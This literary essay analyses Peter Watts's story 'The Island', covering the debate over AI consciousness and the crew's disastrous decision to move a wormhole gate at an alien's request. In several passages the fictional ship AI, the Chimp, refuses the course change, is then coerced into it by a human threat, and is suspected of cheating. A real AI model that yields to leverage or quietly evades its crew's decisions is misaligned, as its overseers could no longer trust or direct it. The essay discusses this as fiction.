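Later that year, in *The Pong Imperative* (2022), Watts wrote about an experiment by Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs. The team grew brain cells over a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed. Within five minutes they were hitting the ball more often than expected by chance, though some cultures did little better than the controls. Kagan said that the cells showed no signs of consciousness.

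Watts thought this was too cautious. He drew on a paper that argued that insects are conscious because they take in information about the world, monitor their own state and combine the two to decide what to do. The cells did a crude version of this. So does the Chimp, which watches the space ahead, keeps track of the ship and acts on both.

Watts's 2024 Atlantic essay, *Conscious AI Is the Second Scariest Kind*, begins with the remark that everyone knows AIs are dangerous, but fewer people admit that they are intelligent and fewer still that they might be conscious. Watts asks why touching a flame should hurt, when a simple rule could make the hand withdraw above a certain temperature. He announced the essay in *Underdog Overdrive* (2024), where he joked that people keep asking him about subjects he has no expertise in and warned that the piece was probably already out of date. One reader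 replied that pain has to be strong enough to override everything else. The response was that an unconscious system could give the danger a very high weight.

Watts has continued to write about minds in strange places. Tachyon Publications lists unlimited brain-computer interfaces and life inside stars among the subjects of *Fold Catastrophes*, his 2026 collection.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, takes fourteen indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and looks for them in the designs of AI systems, without relying on how the systems behave. The Chimp's designers could have applied a test like this to the Chimp, but Sunday can't apply it to the Island because she knows almost nothing about how it works inside.

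In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts don't know whether AI will be conscious and that society won't know either. He also rejects the view that conscious AI is obviously impossible, noting that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. Dehaene is the leading advocate of global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness arises when the brain makes information available to many of its processes at once.

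The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees with this approach. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its current path. The Chimp, the AI that flies the ship, might be conscious on Dehaene's view but probably wouldn't be on Seth's. The Island could be conscious on either view.

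## The decision to move the gate, and why it went wrong

The danger to the Island comes from the burst of radiation when the gate opens, because the robots are building the gate just behind the film. The ship itself is not much of a danger. Comets and asteroids have already punched the film full of holes, which slowly leak gas. Sunday thinks that even a hit on the thinking part would be no worse than a pinprick, because the *Eriophora* would be through before the tissue had time to move.

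### What the signals show

The first signal is a train of identical blips. It starts at about thirteen a second, thins out, and begins again after a minute and a half. Dix checks it for things a scientist might put in a message to strangers, such as pi, the Fibonacci sequence or a multiplication table. He finds none and calls it a shout. Sunday reads the widening gaps as a graph of something slowing down.

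The second signal is more like a road sign. Dark dashes flow across the film along lines that meet at a point off to one side. A round shadow starts where the ship will cross the film, slides along one of these lines, disappears at the edge and starts again. The meeting point is six light seconds, or 1.8 million kilometres, from where the ship will cross, enough room for about three hundred Islands side by side.

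Sunday's reasoning comes to this:

1. The signal is deliberate.
2. It is a request to be spared.
3. A creature that asks and doesn't attack is peaceful.
4. So the crew should move the gate to the place it indicates.

She has good reason to think the signal is deliberate, because it changed when the ship's laser arrived and it tracks the ship's course. It is also reasonable to read it as a plea, because the gate would kill the Island and following the directions would move the gate away. She has much weaker evidence that the Island is peaceful. She has seen no weapons, but she is looking from more than thirty light days away, and her only equipment near the Island is a swarm of construction robots not designed for research.

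In her conclusion, she also confuses sparing the Island with letting it choose the new site. The crew needed to trust the Island only if they let it choose the site, and they could spare it without believing anything good about its character.

### The quarrel over the course

When Sunday first asks for the change, the gate is 182 days ahead. Shifting the ship's path by six light seconds over that distance takes a turn of about a ten-thousandth of a degree, a thousandth of the turn that would seriously damage the ship. The construction site would have to drift sideways at about 115 metres a second. Sunday allows a couple of hundred metres a second, and says the robots can keep building while the site moves.

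The Chimp answers that every such change makes it less certain that the ship and the gate will meet, and that the extra risk exceeds its limits "for no payoff". It sees no payoff only because it doesn't count the Island's survival as one. But its worry about precision is sensible. Sunday says later that an error of one kilometre, on a curve a trillion kilometres long, would kill everyone aboard. She is risking the lives of a sleeping crew without waking any of them to ask.

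So Sunday tries to frighten the Chimp. She argues that a creature with more processing power than the whole civilisation that launched the ship must have learned to defend itself, and that its request may be a last warning. Dix replies that the creature has no weapons, that its signals are slow and that it doesn't even control the whole membrane. The Chimp asks Sunday what she needs to find out. She can't answer honestly, because the robots couldn't build the right instruments before the ship passed the point of no return, and admitting that would leave the Chimp no reason to wait, so she asks for time instead.

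Sunday looks for some way the Island could kill her, since nothing else is likely to save it. When she finds none, she decides that it is harmless. But at most she has shown that it can't hurt the ship. She hasn't considered whether it might hurt something else or use somebody else's weapon. Her earlier warning to the Chimp, which she didn't believe when she gave it, was closer to the truth than her conclusion that the Island is harmless.

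Her threat to leave Dix outside works because it ties the Island's survival to something the Chimp values. But it also lets her win without anyone having to justify the new site. Afterwards she sets her alarm to wake her every couple of weeks in case the Chimp cheats, but she doesn't use that time to find out what is at the new site.

### Why she thought the Island was peaceful

Sunday trusts the Island because of an argument about evolution. She says planets make life violent. Their surfaces gather resources into patches worth fighting over, gravity forces animals to spend energy on skeletons and circulation, and every so often an asteroid wipes out most of what has evolved. Creatures from such places learn that one animal's gain is another's loss. But around DHF428 the light is steady and food drifts in from the dust cloud. Sunday sees no predators, competitors or parasites there, and asks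 how the Island could conceive of an enemy.

But plenty only delays competition, because living things multiply until they run short of something. Once the film had enclosed its star, as it already has in the story, an Island that wanted more film would have had to take it from a neighbour. Sunday also calls the Island perfectly adapted while denying that it ever struggled to survive. Natural selection produces adaptation when some variants leave more descendants than others, so both claims can be true only if somebody designed the Island.

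Mundy Reimer, a reviewer on Goodreads, takes this further. Reimer argues that a creature that gets all the food it needs from every side has no reason to go anywhere, and so no reason to evolve a central brain to steer it. If it has a single mind, something must have selected for one, and Reimer takes that to mean competition. But cold, radiation and comets could favour a mind even without rivals, and an engineered creature, which Julie Nováková thinks the Island probably is, might never have competed at all. Reimer does notice a problem that Sunday missed. If the Island's life is as easy as Sunday believes, so much intelligence is hard to explain, yet she treats it as another sign that the Island is above competition.

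The Chimp had offered Sunday a different explanation of the Island's origin: something might have outlived its planet, clung together and grown into a colony. As examples of such hardy life, it showed her bacteria that survive enormous doses of radiation and tardigrades, tiny animals that can lie dormant close to absolute zero. Sunday dismissed the idea as an insult to the Island. If it were true, the Island's ancestors would have evolved under the same conditions she blames for violence.

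Her worst oversight is simpler: she forgets about the other Islands. She had already made Dix work out that there must be many, but by the time she is defending this one, she describes all the life around the star as "one grand act of symbiosis". Members of the same species, living on the same light, are an organism's most obvious competitors. If Islands are common enough for the ship to head for one by accident, there could easily be another at the new site.

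Sunday's loneliness helps explain the lapse. Nobody has ever answered the crew's calls, and the review *2010 Hugo nominee, novelette* says the story's title refers to that isolation as well as to the alien. In the MetaFilter thread *The Island* (2010), a reader called Solon and Thanks suggests that Sunday needs something better than humanity to exist, because saving it would be one good act in a pointless life. Shortly before the end, Sunday thinks much the same, that she has finally done something worthwhile after millions of wasted years.

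The rest of her mistake comes from contempt. When she tells Dix that the Island is peaceful, he asks how she can know that. It is the best question in the story, and she replies that any normal person would see it in a second. In his review for Reactor, John Klima points out that her narrow viewpoint turns the reader against the AI, while Dix, as devil's advocate, makes the reader question her motives. Klima also thinks that she and the Chimp are more alike than either would admit. The bargain over Dix supports this, since both use him as a means to something else.

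### The ending

As the ship approaches, Sunday considers waking early to talk to the Island, once the delay between question and answer is only an inconvenience. She decides it would be childish. "Angels do not speak to ants," she tells herself, so the two sides exchange only traffic signals.

With about two minutes left, the sun flickers again, and Sunday hopes for a thank-you. Dix notices that the signal is coming from straight ahead and thinks they haven't moved the gate far enough, though they have moved it exactly as far as the Island indicated. The pattern is a disorderly mass of dots and swirls, new to Sunday, and she takes it to mean "stop".

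By then it is too late to do anything. The ship is about seven million kilometres out, and even a half-degree turn would tear it apart while shifting its path by only about sixty thousand kilometres. It goes through the gate, and the burst kills whatever was signalling.

Sunday was right that the Island's signals were deliberate, and probably right that it wanted to be spared. But she wrongly inferred that it was peaceful, and she assumed, without saying so, that the new site was empty.

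### Whether the Island meant to kill

Writing Atlas' *The Island*, a plot summary, states as fact that the Island gave its directions to kill an enemy. Sunday believes this too, but Watts never confirms it. Dix suggests the Island may have thought the place was empty. Sunday realises he is saying this to comfort her and gives it no further thought, but his explanation could still be true.

If six light seconds is a safe distance from an opening gate, as the Island's choice implies, the danger zone is a circle covering about one part in 13,600 of the film. If the film held only thirty Islands, a randomly chosen spot would endanger one of them about once in 450 tries, and Sunday would have good reason to suspect a plot. If it held tens of thousands, almost any spot would endanger one. The larger number looks more likely, because the ship's original course threatened an Island by chance.

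That makes an accident more plausible than Sunday allows. The Island may also have known about its neighbour but cared more about itself, which would fall somewhere between accident and murder. The victim's surprise is puzzling on any of these readings, because the Island noticed the ship from half a light year away, while the other creature apparently failed to react to a construction site drifting towards it for months.

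Sunday concludes from this that every living thing struggles at the expense of others, and that the creature she worshipped was "all too easily understood". Nussbaum, in *The 2010 Hugo Awards*, finds much the same bleak moral in the story. rotorguy64, in *Beyond the Rift by Peter Watts*, sees one of Watts's familiar themes, that intelligence implies malevolence, and complains that here it amounts to little more than a bleak twist. Foz Meadows, who reviewed the same collection for Strange Horizons, disagrees about Watts's work in general and doesn't think it presents violence as an essential or inevitable part of being human.

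One death is enough to refute the claim that space-dwelling life never fights, but not to show that all life does. Sunday has replaced one confident theory of the Island with another, and she still knows almost nothing about it. Dix, who is beside her, is a small counterexample to the idea that all life fights. Earlier she had to explain the word "altruism" to him, and she told him that real unselfishness exists, whatever people say about hidden motives. Now he is trying to make her feel better. The Chimp may have put him up to it, but there is no evidence of that in the scene.

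### Whether the gate should have moved

| | Original site | Site the Island chose |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew knew beforehand | The Island would die | Nobody had checked |
| Who died, or would have died | The Island | The second creature |
| Risk to the ship | The usual risk of a build | A somewhat higher risk of missing the gate |
| Other costs | None | The threat to Dix and a favour owed to the Chimp |

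Going by the known deaths, Sunday gained nothing by moving the gate. One victim died instead of another, and the move took extra effort. That doesn't show she chose badly, because when she decided, the first death was certain and nobody had reason to think the second was.

The Chimp's rule could be defended because an agent that gives no weight to strangers' pleas is hard to trick with one. If the Chimp had held firm, the Island could not have used the ship as a weapon. But the Chimp objected to the loss of precision and never suspected a trick. Under its own plan, it would have killed the Island without hesitation. It was also open to pressure, and gave way as soon as Sunday threatened something it wanted.

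Nováková, in her commentary in *Strangest of All*, blames Sunday's assumptions more than her decision to step in. Sunday insists that the Island is nothing like a human, then judges it by ideas she learned on Earth. Nováková suggests that Sunday could have sent the robots to examine the new site, or transmitted a message there to make sure nobody would be harmed, though she concedes that a survey would probably have used up precious time.

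There was time for at least the message. With the ship travelling at a fifth of the speed of light, a message sent ahead would take a fifth of the remaining time to arrive, and the reply would take another two fifteenths to meet the ship, so Sunday could have had an answer after a third of the time. She puts the time left at 182 days in one place and about four months in another, but either way two thirds of it would have remained when the answer came. The ship would still have needed only a tiny turn. A creature at the new site might not have understood her or replied, but the robots could have looked for it in the same period.

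Watts's numbers count against the bleakest interpretation, that nobody could have done well because the ship can't stop and the film surrounds the star. The gate was already behind the film, with more than a hundred million kilometres of mostly empty space between it and the star. If six light seconds is a safe distance, the robots could have moved the gate that far inwards along the ship's existing course, putting it out of range of every part of the film without the ship having to turn. The Chimp had no reason to look for a site like that, and Sunday stopped looking once the Island had given her a location.
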